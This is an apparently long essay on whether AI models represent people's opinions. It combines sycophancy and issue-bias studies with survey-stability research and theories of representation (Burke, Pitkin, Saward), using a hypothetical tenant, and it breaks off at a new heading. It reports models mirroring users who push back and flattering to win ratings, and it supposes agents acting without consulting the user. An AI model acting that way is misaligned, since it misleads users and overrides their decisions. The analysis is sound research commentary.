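People ask chatbots for writing help far more often than they ask them to fill in surveys, so it is worth checking what models write. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models produce text on 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. With neutrally worded requests, GPT mostly wrote balanced text, on 77 of the issues. Grok wrote only in favour of the proposal on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly against the proposal on any issue. A model that supports so many proposals and opposes none may be following the request more than any political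 view, and it would be hard to tell the two apart with a questionnaire.

Nogueira and colleagues tested how models respond when the user has a view. They ran five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 models from around early 2026, on 38 topics from gun access to vaccine safety. Another model played a user who was in favour, against or undecided. In half of the conversations this user kept pressing the tested model for its opinion, and in the rest the user argued without ever asking for one. A separate model then judged the tested model's final position. If the tested model sided with the supporter in one conversation and with the opponent in another, the researchers counted it as mirroring the user on that topic, which is a form of sycophancy.

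The median model mirrored the user on 50.0 per cent of topics when the user asked and on 78.9 per cent when the user argued, though individual models varied widely. The paper describes the increase as two- to threefold, but the medians give a factor of about 1.6.

| Model | Mirrors the user: asked | Mirrors the user: argued with | Holds its position: asked | Holds its position: argued with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
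| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% | 21.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% | 31.6% | 10.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9% | 89.5% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% | 55.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 50.0% | 60.5% |

A survey of Gemini 3.1 Pro would reveal little about its tendency to give way when someone argues with it. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 don't give way like this, and Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to training.

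Depending on the model, between 24 and 74 per cent of topics changed category when the user argued instead of asking. Some of these changes are due to chance. When the researchers repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, the judge's verdict changed in about a fifth of them, and each topic's category is based on three verdicts. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any single topic. A model can also have a low rate of change because it mirrors the user in both kinds of conversation, which is the main reason Mistral Large 3 had the lowest rate.

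On some subjects, most models' answers change little with the user's views. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) told assistants that the user was either strongly sceptical of climate science or strongly convinced by it. For four of the systems, the average answers to these two users differed by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale. None of the systems softened its condemnation of Nazism for a user sympathetic to it. Answers seem to stay stable when there is strong evidence or a settled norm, and a city's lease rule has neither.

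This matters because a model can match a population perfectly and still offer each member of it nothing but agreement. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, distinguish a model's answers averaged over all users from the answers it gives to a user who has expressed a particular view. The two are linked by

P(y | x) = Σ P(u) · P(y | x, u)

where x is the question, y is the model's answer, u is the view the user expresses, and the sum runs over all the views. Suppose 60 per cent of a city's residents support the lease rule and 40 per cent oppose it, and a model always agrees with whoever is talking to it. Then P(y | x, u) is 1 when y equals u and 0 otherwise, and the formula reduces to P(u). The model's answers, taken together, split 60–40 exactly as the residents do. It satisfies distributional pluralism, yet no resident ever hears an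 objection. The tenant who says yes to the rule gets a yes back, and her move in six months never comes up.

Vishwarupe and colleagues support the argument with only a small test of two models, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the test. Although they accept that matching a population has its uses, they object that researchers treat it as sufficient. They argue that a user in a conversation needs disagreement to stay visible and the model to change its position because of reasons, not pressure. A standard opinion benchmark doesn't include any user's view in the prompt, so it measures neither the average answer of a model that agrees with each user nor what the model would tell the tenant.

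### Predicting a person and acting for her

Defenders of opinion benchmarks can answer much of this with better methods. Researchers can shuffle the options and word each question from both sides. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers, drawing at least 100 samples (most earlier studies drew between one and ten), and reporting several measures, including one of how answers relate to each other. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing the model in ways that resemble how people will use it in a given application, and limiting conclusions to that application. The multi-turn experiments are another such improvement. A model that did well on all of these tests would show that it can predict answers reliably and in realistic combinations, and that it keeps its answers when a user pushes back. The tests would not show what the model, or the company running it, will use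 the predictions for.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that the tenant would pay up to $150 a month extra for the security of a twelve-month lease. An agent negotiating for her keeps that figure to itself and tries to get the lease at the ordinary rent. An agent negotiating for the landlord asks for the extra $150. Both agents can run on the same model, with the same prediction and match score.

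Decision theory separates the two ingredients. An agent that chooses well picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(y | a) · V(a, y)

where P(y | a) is the probability that the tenant responds in way y to the action, and V(a, y) is how good the result is. An opinion benchmark is at best a test of P. V depends on whose gains count, and whoever builds or runs the agent decides that. Greater accuracy in P makes the agent more effective whichever V it has, so a better match score makes the landlord's agent more dangerous to her. Nor does an accurate prediction of her present answers show how she would respond once she learned about the conflict between the rule and her move.

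A developer could try to close the gap by instructing the agent to do whatever the tenant would say. Accuracy would then matter a great deal, but so would whether the agent follows the instruction, which the score doesn't measure. Evidence on advice gives some reason to doubt that it would. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), users told models which way they leaned before asking for guidance, so the models didn't have to predict it. The models had much the same information about the user but responded differently. On public policy questions, GPT, Qwen and Ministral amplified the user's lean, Grok 4.6 overrode it with its own view, and Claude Sonnet and Muse tended to reach no verdict. The pull towards the model's own opinion was strongest on moral questions.

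The stakes are higher when the model can act as well as advise. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, point out that agents keep records, use tools and hand tasks to other systems over many steps, so an evaluation has to cover how they settle conflicts and when they bring a human back in. For the tenant, that means checking whether an agent with access to her calendar would consult her before signing a year's lease in her name.

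## How much do survey answers reveal about what people think?

A model that predicts the tenant's survey answer perfectly gives us no more information about her than the answer does. If she would have said no a month later, or after a different opening question, the answer it predicted depended partly on the timing or the questionnaire. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people's answers shift this way. They disagree about whether such people have no opinion, several conflicting ones, or a firm one that the question measures badly.

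### Converse and the people without opinions

The American political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same policy questions in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Party loyalty was much steadier. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have repeated their positions.

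Converse then tested an explanation on the least stable item, a proposal that the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. The explanation was that some people have a fixed view and the rest answer at random. Anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews would then belong to the random group, so the correlation between their second and third answers would be zero. Those who didn't change sides would be a mixture, since some random answerers repeat themselves by luck, and Converse calculated that their correlation would be 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for people who changed sides and 0.49 for those who didn't.

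Converse concluded that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on the housing question. The other questions fitted his model less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had changed their minds. He called highly unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the reference article *Philip Converse*. If he was right, most answers to the housing question expressed no real opinion for a model to match.

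### Answering from what comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explained the same instability without supposing that people have no opinions. They assume that most people have reasons, which they call considerations, for favouring each side of most issues. In their theory, people answer a question by averaging the considerations in mind at that moment, which depend partly on chance and are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently.

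A teacher surveyed in May 1987 emphatically favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher felt strongly both times, first about schools and then about the size of government.

If 80 per cent of someone's considerations favour yes and she bases her answer on one chosen at random, she will say yes 80 per cent of the time and give the same answer in two interviews 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she draws three considerations and follows the majority, she will say yes about 90 per cent of the time and give the same answer twice about 81 per cent of the time. People who think more about an issue should therefore give steadier answers. Later research cited by Zaller and Feldman found this among people who know more about politics.

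This account is hard to distinguish from Converse's. Suppose two cities of 100 people answer the same yes-or-no question several times. In City A, 36 people have fixed views and 64 answer at random. In City B, half the people lean towards yes and half towards no, and each person gives the answer they lean towards 80 per cent of the time.

| Number who give the same answer | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
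| In two interviews | 68 | 68 |
| In three interviews | 52 | 52 |
| In four interviews | 44 | 41 |

Three interviews, the number Converse had, can't distinguish City A from City B. Even the zero correlation he found appears in both, because people in City B who have just changed sides are equally likely to lean either way. But representing the two cities would be very different tasks, because most people in City A have no view on the issue to represent, while everyone in City B has a lean that a patient listener could discover.

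Zaller and Feldman looked directly for the considerations behind people's answers. In the 1987 study, interviewers questioned 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June about jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. One group answered each question and then described what had just gone through their minds. Between 36 and 48 per cent showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. The other group discussed the ideas in the question before answering, and about 75 per cent showed some ambivalence. In the first group, 87 to 96 per cent of people whose remarks all favoured one side across both interviews gave the same answer both times. Among people whose remarks were evenly divided, 50 to 59 per cent did, but there were only seven to eleven of them on each issue.

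Ambivalence within a single interview, however, barely predicted who would change sides. Like the teacher, people could sound certain each time and still contradict themselves from one interview to the next. An AI agent that interviews someone only once could therefore mistake a confident tone for a settled view.

### Why the questionnaire changes the answer

If people answer based on the considerations they have in mind, anything that brings another one to mind can change their answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 per cent of respondents were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure was 73 per cent among respondents who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most of them favoured. The earlier question had presumably made them think about fairness between the two countries. The wording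 of a question can also change answers. Polls during the Korean and Vietnam wars found more support for American involvement when the question mentioned communism.

The theory also predicts that a new consideration will make little difference to someone whose reasons already favour one side, and more to someone who has mixed feelings. Tourangeau and colleagues found this pattern in 1989 experiments that Zaller and Feldman cite. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important, an earlier question shifted answers by 19 percentage points on average, while other respondents' answers did not change. The shift ranged from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending.

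The 37 and 73 per cent figures each show what people said with particular considerations in mind, so neither is the correct level of support with an error added. Researchers can shuffle the answer options to remove a model's preference for the letter A, because the letter has nothing to do with the issue. But fairness between countries is a relevant reason, so a survey that leaves it out isn't more neutral than one that mentions it. The results of an opinion benchmark therefore depend on whether the pollster chose to mention it.

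Respondents sometimes answer to show support for their party or to tease a pollster they think is biased, so some answers may not be meant to report an opinion.

Asking people to think before they answer doesn't necessarily make their answers more dependable. Zaller and Feldman expected it to, but among the least politically aware, the correlation between May and June answers about jobs was 0.68 for people who answered straight away and 0.45 for those who first discussed the question. The comparison is flawed, because only the people who answered straight away could say that they had no interest in the issue, which removed many people who were likely to change their answers. But other experiments, by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, also found that asking people for their reasons made their stated attitudes worse predictors of what they would do. Wilson's explanation is that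 people asked for reasons think of arguments and neglect their feelings.

### What averaging recovers

A third view is that people have stable opinions but single questions measure them badly. The tenant may know what she thinks about renting but not whether that makes her "support" or "strongly support" a vaguely worded rule. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder tested this in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) by averaging many questions on one broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. The more questions they combined, the more stable people's measured positions became, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty. The combined scores also predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did.

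A standard formula from psychological testing shows why averaging has such a large effect. If r is the correlation between two measurements of the same opinion with one question each, the correlation between two averages of k such questions is

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

provided that all the questions measure the same thing and their errors are independent. If r is 0.4, then r_k is 0.77 for five questions and 0.87 for ten.

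The amount of error in a single answer depends on the question and the method. Zaller and Feldman estimate that error accounts for half or more of the variation in answers to a typical item. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* gives a lower estimate for its questions, with 23 per cent of the variation due to random error and 76 per cent due to people's underlying positions. Even at that lower level of error, a model that predicted everyone's underlying position exactly would correlate with their answers at only √0.76, or about 0.87. A model with a higher correlation would be matching some of the random error.

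An average of a person's answers is steadier than a single answer, but that doesn't show what the noise is. Zaller and Feldman would expect the same result, because they also think a person's answers vary around a stable central tendency. Ansolabehere and colleagues do refute the idea that most voters' political views are incoherent. So in a benchmark about one person, a model can aim at something real, her general outlook on an area of policy. But a vote on the lease rule is a single item. Ten answers about housing might show that she generally favours protecting tenants, and a model relying on them would vote yes and leave her with the empty flat.

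Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended surveys on different grounds, arguing that the public as a whole has steadier and more sensible opinions than its members. This is partly because individual changes largely cancel out. In City B, 32 people in 100 change their answer between two interviews, but as many move towards yes as away from it. In a poll of 1,000 such people, the share saying yes would typically change by only one or two percentage points. Page and Shapiro also found that when collective opinion changes over weeks or months, the content of television news in that period accounts for most of the change.

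This defence is stronger for benchmarks that compare models with groups, such as OpinionQA, because a group's distribution of answers is fairly stable even when individual answers are not. But a stable figure can still mislead. Suppose that 36 of 100 people in City A have fixed views, and 30 of them say yes, while the other 64 answer at random and split evenly. Repeated polls will find 62 per cent in favour, although 83 per cent of those with an opinion are in favour. A model that matches the 62 per cent matches a mix of opinions and random answers. Aggregation also does not remove errors that many people share. If most tenants overlook the same clause of the lease rule, their mistakes will push the result in the same direction.

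### Estimating what informed people would say

Some political scientists have tried to measure such shared errors by calculating how people would answer if they knew more. They start with a survey that also tests respondents' political knowledge and fit a model such as

P(yes) = σ(a + b·K + c·X + d·K·X)

Here K is a person's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, X stands for characteristics such as income or race, and σ is the logistic function. The last term allows the effect of knowledge to vary with these characteristics. The researchers then set K to 1 for everyone, leave X as it is, and recalculate the result.

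Invented figures for the lease rule show what this does. Of 100 residents, 50 rent and 50 own their homes.

| | Number of people | Share who support the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Renters, less informed | 40 | 80% |
| Renters, well informed | 10 | 60% |
| Owners, less informed | 20 | 40% |
| Owners, well informed | 30 | 30% |

Currently, 55 residents support the rule. If all renters supported it at the same rate as well-informed renters, and all owners at the same rate as well-informed owners, support would fall from a majority to a minority of 45. Polling only well-informed residents would have given 37.5 per cent, but most of them are owners, whereas the regression keeps renters at half of the city.

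In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes using this approach to compare people's votes in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with those they would have cast if "fully informed". Being fully informed would have changed an individual's probability of voting for a candidate by about ten percentage points on average. Much of this cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy questions from 1988 and 1992. He found that the public appeared more progressive on some issues than it would have if well informed, and more conservative on others, with no general shift to the left or right. Later simulations that included the decision whether to vote found smaller effects on election results. Knowledge mainly raised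 turnout and strengthened existing leanings, and the few votes it changed largely cancelled out.

All of these estimates assume that, once the characteristics in X are accounted for, informed and uninformed people differ only in what they know. In the example, the well-informed renters might oppose the rule because they have secure professional jobs and move often. If so, learning the same facts would not bring the other renters to share their view, because those renters would still fear eviction. The simulated drop from 55 to 45 would then reflect the interests of mobile professionals. Adding characteristics to X helps only if the survey recorded the ones that matter.

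Martin Gilens avoided this assumption in survey experiments published in 2001. He gave randomly chosen respondents a specific fact, for instance about the crime rate or the share of the federal budget spent on foreign aid, and compared their answers with those of people who hadn't received it. Random selection meant the groups did not otherwise differ systematically. The facts changed people's views, most of all among those with high general political knowledge, whom a regression would have treated as already informed. However, each experiment tests only the facts the researcher thought to include.

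Neither method would have helped the tenant much. The regression would give her a 60 per cent chance of supporting the rule, which is the rate among informed renters. She has overlooked a conflict with her own plans, and no general knowledge test or fact about housing policy covers that. *A different take on the deliberative poll* (Sturgis, 2005) describes a more ambitious remedy for non-attitudes, in which researchers inform a random sample of people, let them discuss the issue and ask them again.

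### What people say they value in an AI's answers

People may report their preferences more reliably when the subject is something they use themselves. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up 530 people about 22 months after they had written how they would like an AI to behave. When shown their old answers, 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their preferences. That is far steadier than the answers in Converse's interviews, but the test was easier, because people only had to approve their old answers, not produce them again.

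What someone says consistently may still be a poor guide to what they will choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this with data collected in late 2023 for the PRISM study. Participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's responses had qualities such as being factual, safe, creative or helpful. They then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models responded to the same message, and the participant scored every response from 1 to 100, free to depart from their earlier ratings. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models. It compares the scores one person gave to different responses to the same message, which removes differences between generous and strict raters.

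Response length, which the survey had never mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with the scores. An increase of one standard deviation in length, a typical amount of variation between responses to the same message, was associated with 5.56 more points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average.

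Whether people's priorities matched their scores depended on how Chen and colleagues measured qualities such as safety and creativity. They first used simple features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a measure of safety. By this measure, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reward it any more than others did; the average difference was 0.00 points. They also used other participants' judgements of how safe, factual or creative each model was. Here people did reward the qualities they had prioritised, by an extra 0.85 points for each standard deviation increase in the importance they gave them, though this is small compared with the effect of length. Most of the text features matched readers' perceptions only weakly, so the zero partly reflects poor measurement and doesn't show that people misreport their values.

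More concrete statements were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight when scoring, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their rankings of the abstract qualities added no detectable information about how much weight they gave length.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a person would score higher. A model that treated everyone alike got 65.8 per cent of pairs right. They tried adding each person's stated priorities in different ways, but none detectably improved on this. Adding the requests people had made in other conversations gained 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average person gained 1.11. They found evidence that people's tastes differ in stable ways, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate those tastes precisely, so longer histories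 might do better.

The scores are no more accurate a record of what people want than their stated priorities are. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are and prefer responses that agree with them. If someone asks for accuracy but gives high scores to confident agreement, a model trained to match her scores would learn to flatter her.

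## Does a representative owe people their opinions or their interests?

In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters who had just elected him to the British Parliament that they did not want a flatterer. Bristol's other new member had said that voters should be able to give their representatives binding instructions, but Burke refused to take any. His speech became the classic case for representatives as trustees, like the model that votes against the lease rule on the tenant's behalf. His colleague was defending the view that representatives are delegates.

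### Burke's reasons

Burke said that he should give great weight to voters' wishes, highly respect their opinions, and always put their interest before his own. But he would not give up his judgement for them. A representative, he said, "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

Burke accepted that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail over his. But he thought that making laws required reasoning, and that instructions from voters would fix the outcome before the discussion began. The people making the decision might then be three hundred miles from the people hearing the arguments.

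Burke also thought a member should seek the good of the whole nation, and he called Parliament "a deliberative assembly of one nation, with one interest, that of the whole". If Bristol had an interest, or formed a hasty opinion, that clearly conflicted with the good of everyone else, he thought its member should not try to advance it. Burke's trustee would therefore sometimes vote against both voters' opinions and their interests, although people often describe a trustee as someone who protects voters' interests from their mistaken opinions. A model that followed his principles might predict that the lease rule would leave the tenant paying for an empty flat and still vote for it, because it rated the rule as good for the city.

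*The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967) explains why Burke was so confident that a member could judge people's interests. Burke thought interests were few, broad, mostly economic and independent of any particular person. He would speak of the agricultural interest, not of what individual farmers wanted. Birmingham elected no members, but he held that Bristol's members represented it "virtually" because both shared the trading interest. He also believed that most people could not govern themselves and that a natural elite should discover what was good for the nation. Pitkin notes that he almost never mentions an individual's interest. His theory could recognise tenants' shared interest in secure housing, but it could not take account of one tenant's plan to move away in six months.

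We can reject Burke's elitism and keep his point about discussion. A representative who has heard arguments or found facts that people haven't should be able to use them, as should the model that found the job plan in the tenant's calendar. But the three hundred miles mattered because a member could not consult the voters in the middle of a debate. A model can ask the tenant in seconds, so distance is not a good reason for it to act without asking. A better reason is that she doesn't have time to consider every issue on which it might act for her.

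### Why people might prefer a delegate

The simplest argument for delegates is that the decision belongs to the people it affects. According to Pitkin, defenders of binding instructions say that voters send a representative to do something they fully understand and could have done themselves. The tenant may have good reasons for saying yes that a model has missed, such as concern for her neighbours. Even if she is mistaken, she can object that she had the right to make that mistake.

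Delegates also offer some protection against bad rulers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, who warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." Any representative can claim to know better than the voters, including a self-serving one. If a property company ran the model that votes no on the lease rule, it could describe the vote as good judgement on the tenant's behalf. It would find it harder to explain why a model meant to follow her instructions had voted against them.

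Representing people's opinions has the practical advantage of being easier to check. Anyone who knows what people asked for and how their representative voted can compare the two, but checking whether a vote was in people's interests requires agreement on what those interests are.

Burke's own career gives some support to both sides. According to an editor's note to Burke's speech, his votes against the wishes of his Bristol constituents caused so much discontent that he could not have won in 1780. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which he held until he retired in 1794. The editor thinks Burke may well have been right on the issues in dispute. If so, the voters punished him for good judgement. But they could only stop him from representing Bristol, and he stayed in Parliament without their consent.

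A delegate needs to know what people want, however, and a survey answer is not an instruction. Pitkin describes a range of positions from strict delegate to fully independent trustee. At the strict end, a representative acts only on explicit instructions. A more moderate rule allows some discretion but requires consultation before anything new or controversial. A looser one lets the representative do what he thinks people would want until they tell him otherwise. The model that predicts the tenant would say yes satisfies only this last rule, because she never asked anyone to vote yes. If the city counts the model's vote before she hears of it, she also has no chance to correct it.

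### Acting for someone

Predicting what people would do is a doubtful guide to representing them, even for a delegate. Pitkin imagines attending a financial conference for a man called Jones, who sent a representative because he is bad with figures. If Jones had to decide for himself, he would give up in horror and probably choose wrongly, but his representative has no duty to do the same. On an opinion benchmark, however, a model simulating Jones would get full marks for reproducing his mistakes.

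The example depends on a distinction between resembling people and acting for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four views of representation that Pitkin identified, which attend to different things:

- *Formalistic* representation concerns the arrangements that give a representative the position and let people punish or correct whoever holds it (authorisation and accountability).
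- *Descriptive* representation is resemblance, for example in appearance, interests or experience.
- *Symbolic* representation depends on what a representative means to people and whether they accept it as standing for them, as a monarch may stand for a country.
- *Substantive* representation is acting on people's behalf and in their interest.

A model whose answers have the same distribution as a group's is at most a descriptive representative, and it resembles the group only in its answers. A model that casts the tenant's vote as she would have cast it goes further by acting as her delegate. Whether it had any right to cast her vote is a formalistic question, which even predicting her vote perfectly would not answer.

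People can have good reasons to want a representative who resembles them. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that members of disadvantaged groups particularly need a representative from their own group when they distrust other groups or haven't fully worked out what their interests are. Tenants who elect a tenant can expect her to notice problems that nobody raised in the campaign, because she will face those problems too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model, which won't face them. Its answers come from training or from a description in its prompt, so its agreement with someone on a survey is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new question than the same agreement from a person would be. Resemblance has limits even among people. Iris Marion Young, another theorist, pointed out that a Latino representative might inadvertently speak for straight Latinos at the expense of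 gay and lesbian ones.

In Pitkin's own account, acting for others means acting in their interest while staying responsive to them. People need not have a wish on every matter, but when they express one, their representative should normally carry it out. A representative who goes against it needs a good reason based on their interest, and owes them an explanation.

By this standard, the model that found the job plan and voted no falls short because it never gave the tenant its reason. A model that found the plan and voted yes anyway would also fall short, because it would be following her answer despite evidence that she would withdraw it. The model that explains the conflict before voting does best, since she can reply that she has dropped the plan or cares more about her neighbours. So matching her survey answers is neither sufficient nor necessary for representing her interests. A mismatch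 still matters, because it identifies a vote the model should explain to her.

Pitkin's account is weakest on what counts as an interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she never adequately specified how to identify people's objective interests, though she relied on them to judge whether a representative had gone too far. Asking representatives for their reasons helps only if people can tell good reasons from bad ones.

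### Three questions inside one distinction

The words "delegate" and "trustee" also combine choices that don't have to go together. Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that theorists should ask separately whose good a representative seeks, whose judgement they follow, and how responsive they are to sanctions such as losing office. Two possible answers to each question give eight kinds of representative instead of two.

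Burke sought the good of the nation, relied on his own judgement and did not let the threat of losing his seat change his votes. A lawyer may also rely mainly on her own judgement, but she seeks the good of one client, who can dismiss her. If the tenant supports the lease rule for the sake of other tenants, a model that obeys her is following her judgement about the city's good, possibly against her own interests. So whether a representative follows instructions as a delegate or uses its own judgement as a trustee doesn't determine whose interests it serves.

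The three models in the tenant's case might all aim at her good. They differ mainly in whose judgement decides. The model that predicts her yes relies on her judgement at the time of the survey, and the model that acts on the job plan relies on its own. The model that asks tells her something she had missed, then lets her decide. Researchers who test models as delegates and trustees, as Fulay, Zhu and colleagues do, are mostly varying whose judgement decides.

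The discussion so far doesn't determine how the models would respond to sanctions. Politicians may change their behavior to keep a seat, but with a model the pressure usually falls on the company that runs it, which can retrain or replace the model. More pressure isn't always better for the user. If a company adjusts its model after every low rating, the model becomes highly responsive and may end up as the flatterer Burke warned about.

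According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge identified four forms of representation by studying how American legislators behave. In *promissory* representation, legislators answer for the promises they made in the last campaign. In *anticipatory* representation, they do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. *Gyroscopic* representatives rely on their own experience and principles, and *surrogate* representatives act for people outside their districts. Only the promissory form works through the usual process of authorisation and accountability, but Mansbridge considers all four legitimate and judges each by different criteria.

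Under anticipatory representation, matching someone's current answers can be a mistake. If the tenant will regret answering yes once she is paying for an empty flat, a representative who cares how she will judge the vote later should vote no today. A benchmark based on her survey would count that vote as an error.

Match scores are more useful for gyroscopic representation, in which people choose a representative for her values and then let her act on them. They need to know her values to make that choice, and a survey of a model's default stance could help someone choose a model the same way. But the choice makes sense only if the stance holds. In the conversations that Nogueira and colleagues ran, several models dropped their stance when the user argued with them, so a user might choose a model for a view that it abandons at the first objection.

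### Representatives who shape what they represent

Delegates and trustees both seem to need something that exists before they start work, either opinions to follow or interests to serve. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) treats representation as a claim that someone makes and that other people can accept or reject. He questions the usual view that representation is a fact established by elections.

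His scheme has five parts. A *maker* puts forward a *subject* as standing for an *object*, which is related to a *referent*, and offers the claim to an *audience*. Suppose a company tells a city council that its model speaks for local tenants. The company is the maker, the model is the subject and the council is the audience. The referent is the city's actual tenants, and the object is the company's picture of them, such as the persona "a low-income tenant who fears eviction". That persona may be accurate in what it includes and still leave out a tenant's plan to move.

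Saward thinks that people who claim to represent a group partly create that group. *Making representations*, a commentary on his work, asks what role the actual group can then play, since it seems natural to judge a claim about tenants by comparing it with the tenants themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saward answers that theorists cannot know what people's interests are, so the people being represented should have the final say.

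Disch (2011) reaches a similar view from the evidence on unstable opinions. Researchers expect a democracy to respond to what people prefer, but they also find that preferences depend on context, as the answers about communist reporters did. Disch blames this conflict on the researchers' expectations, not on the public. In her account, representatives mobilise people and help form their preferences as a normal part of democratic politics. She argues that reflexivity makes this process legitimate, which roughly means that people can notice and challenge how others speak for them.

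If she is right, a match score can rise for two different reasons. Suppose 60 per cent of tenants support the lease rule, and a widely used model answers yes 90 per cent of the time. Its developers could retrain it to answer yes 60 per cent of the time, or the model could keep giving users arguments for the rule until 90 per cent of tenants supported it. Either way, the next survey would show a perfect match. To tell the two apart, someone would have to measure people's opinions before and after they used the model, and find out whether they had heard the case against the rule.

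If representatives wholly created what they represent, there would be no basis for criticising them. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* avoids this problem by distinguishing acting for someone (x represents y) from portraying someone as something (x represents y as z). The tenant exists before anyone portrays her as a supporter of strict leases, even if the portrayal later affects how she sees herself, so a representative can help to shape her views and still have a duty to respond to her. This seems right in her case, because a company can change what she thinks about the rule, but she will still owe rent on the empty flat however the company describes her.

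### Two ways to agree with the same voters

Delegates are appealing partly because people can check their work. But even researchers who agree that a representative should follow constituents' opinions still measure agreement in ways that give opposite results. Ahler and Broockman (2018), in *The Delegate Paradox*, illustrate the problem with five constituents of Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman from California, who said in a 2009 survey how they would have voted on five bills that Congress considered that year. In the table, 1 is the liberal position and 0 the conservative one. The moderate in the last column is hypothetical.

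| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Schiff | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledbetter Act (equal pay) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SCHIP (children's health insurance) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Economic stimulus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean energy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obamacare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of liberal positions | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

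Many studies of polarisation compare overall ideology, measured here as the share of positions that are liberal. The voters' average is 0.72. Schiff's score of 1.0 is 0.28 away from that average and the moderate's is 0.08 away, so by this measure the district should replace Schiff with the moderate.

The other method is to count agreements bill by bill. Five voters and five bills make 25 comparisons. Schiff agrees with the voters in 18 of them, or 0.72. The moderate votes differently from Schiff only on the stimulus, where she agrees with Voters 2 and 4 instead of Voters 1, 3 and 5. She therefore has 17 agreements, or 0.68 (the manuscript prints 0.64, but the votes it lists give 0.68). Three of the five voters agree with Schiff on more bills than with the moderate. He looks extreme because a majority of the voters took the liberal side on every bill, though it wasn't always the same majority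 and none of the five took that side every time.

Ahler and Broockman found the same pattern across the House of Representatives, using about 240,000 survey responses from six years. Members who always sided with the majority in their districts would still have looked more polarised than their constituents. Actual members, especially Republicans, were even more polarised. Ideological distance from constituents also didn't reliably indicate poor agreement with them on bills. The correlation between members' shortfalls on the two measures ranged from −0.23 to 0.75, depending on the party and year.

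People's answers on single issues may be noisy, but they evidently contain preferences that a general outlook leaves out. If the answers were mostly noise around a stable outlook, a representative should follow the outlook, and the ideology measure could be defended. Ahler and Broockman tested this with 513 people who had stated their views on 27 issues two months earlier. Each person chose between pairs of invented politicians, described by their positions on four of those issues. People tended to choose the politician whose ideology was closer to theirs, but this tendency disappeared when the researchers compared pairs with the same difference in issue agreement.

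Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, explains that an ideology score measures how consistently someone takes one side, not how moderate their views are. A voter with one very liberal view and one very conservative view gets a score in the middle. Broockman asked Americans to choose among seven policies, from far left to far right, on each of twelve issues. On a typical issue, about 30 per cent chose one of the two most left-wing policies, but almost nobody's average across the issues was that far left.

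The same problem affects general descriptions of a model's politics, such as its position on the Political Compass. Suppose a model takes the liberal side on five issues and the conservative side on another five, and a user does the reverse. Both would get the same centrist score, though they disagree on all ten issues.

### How much people care

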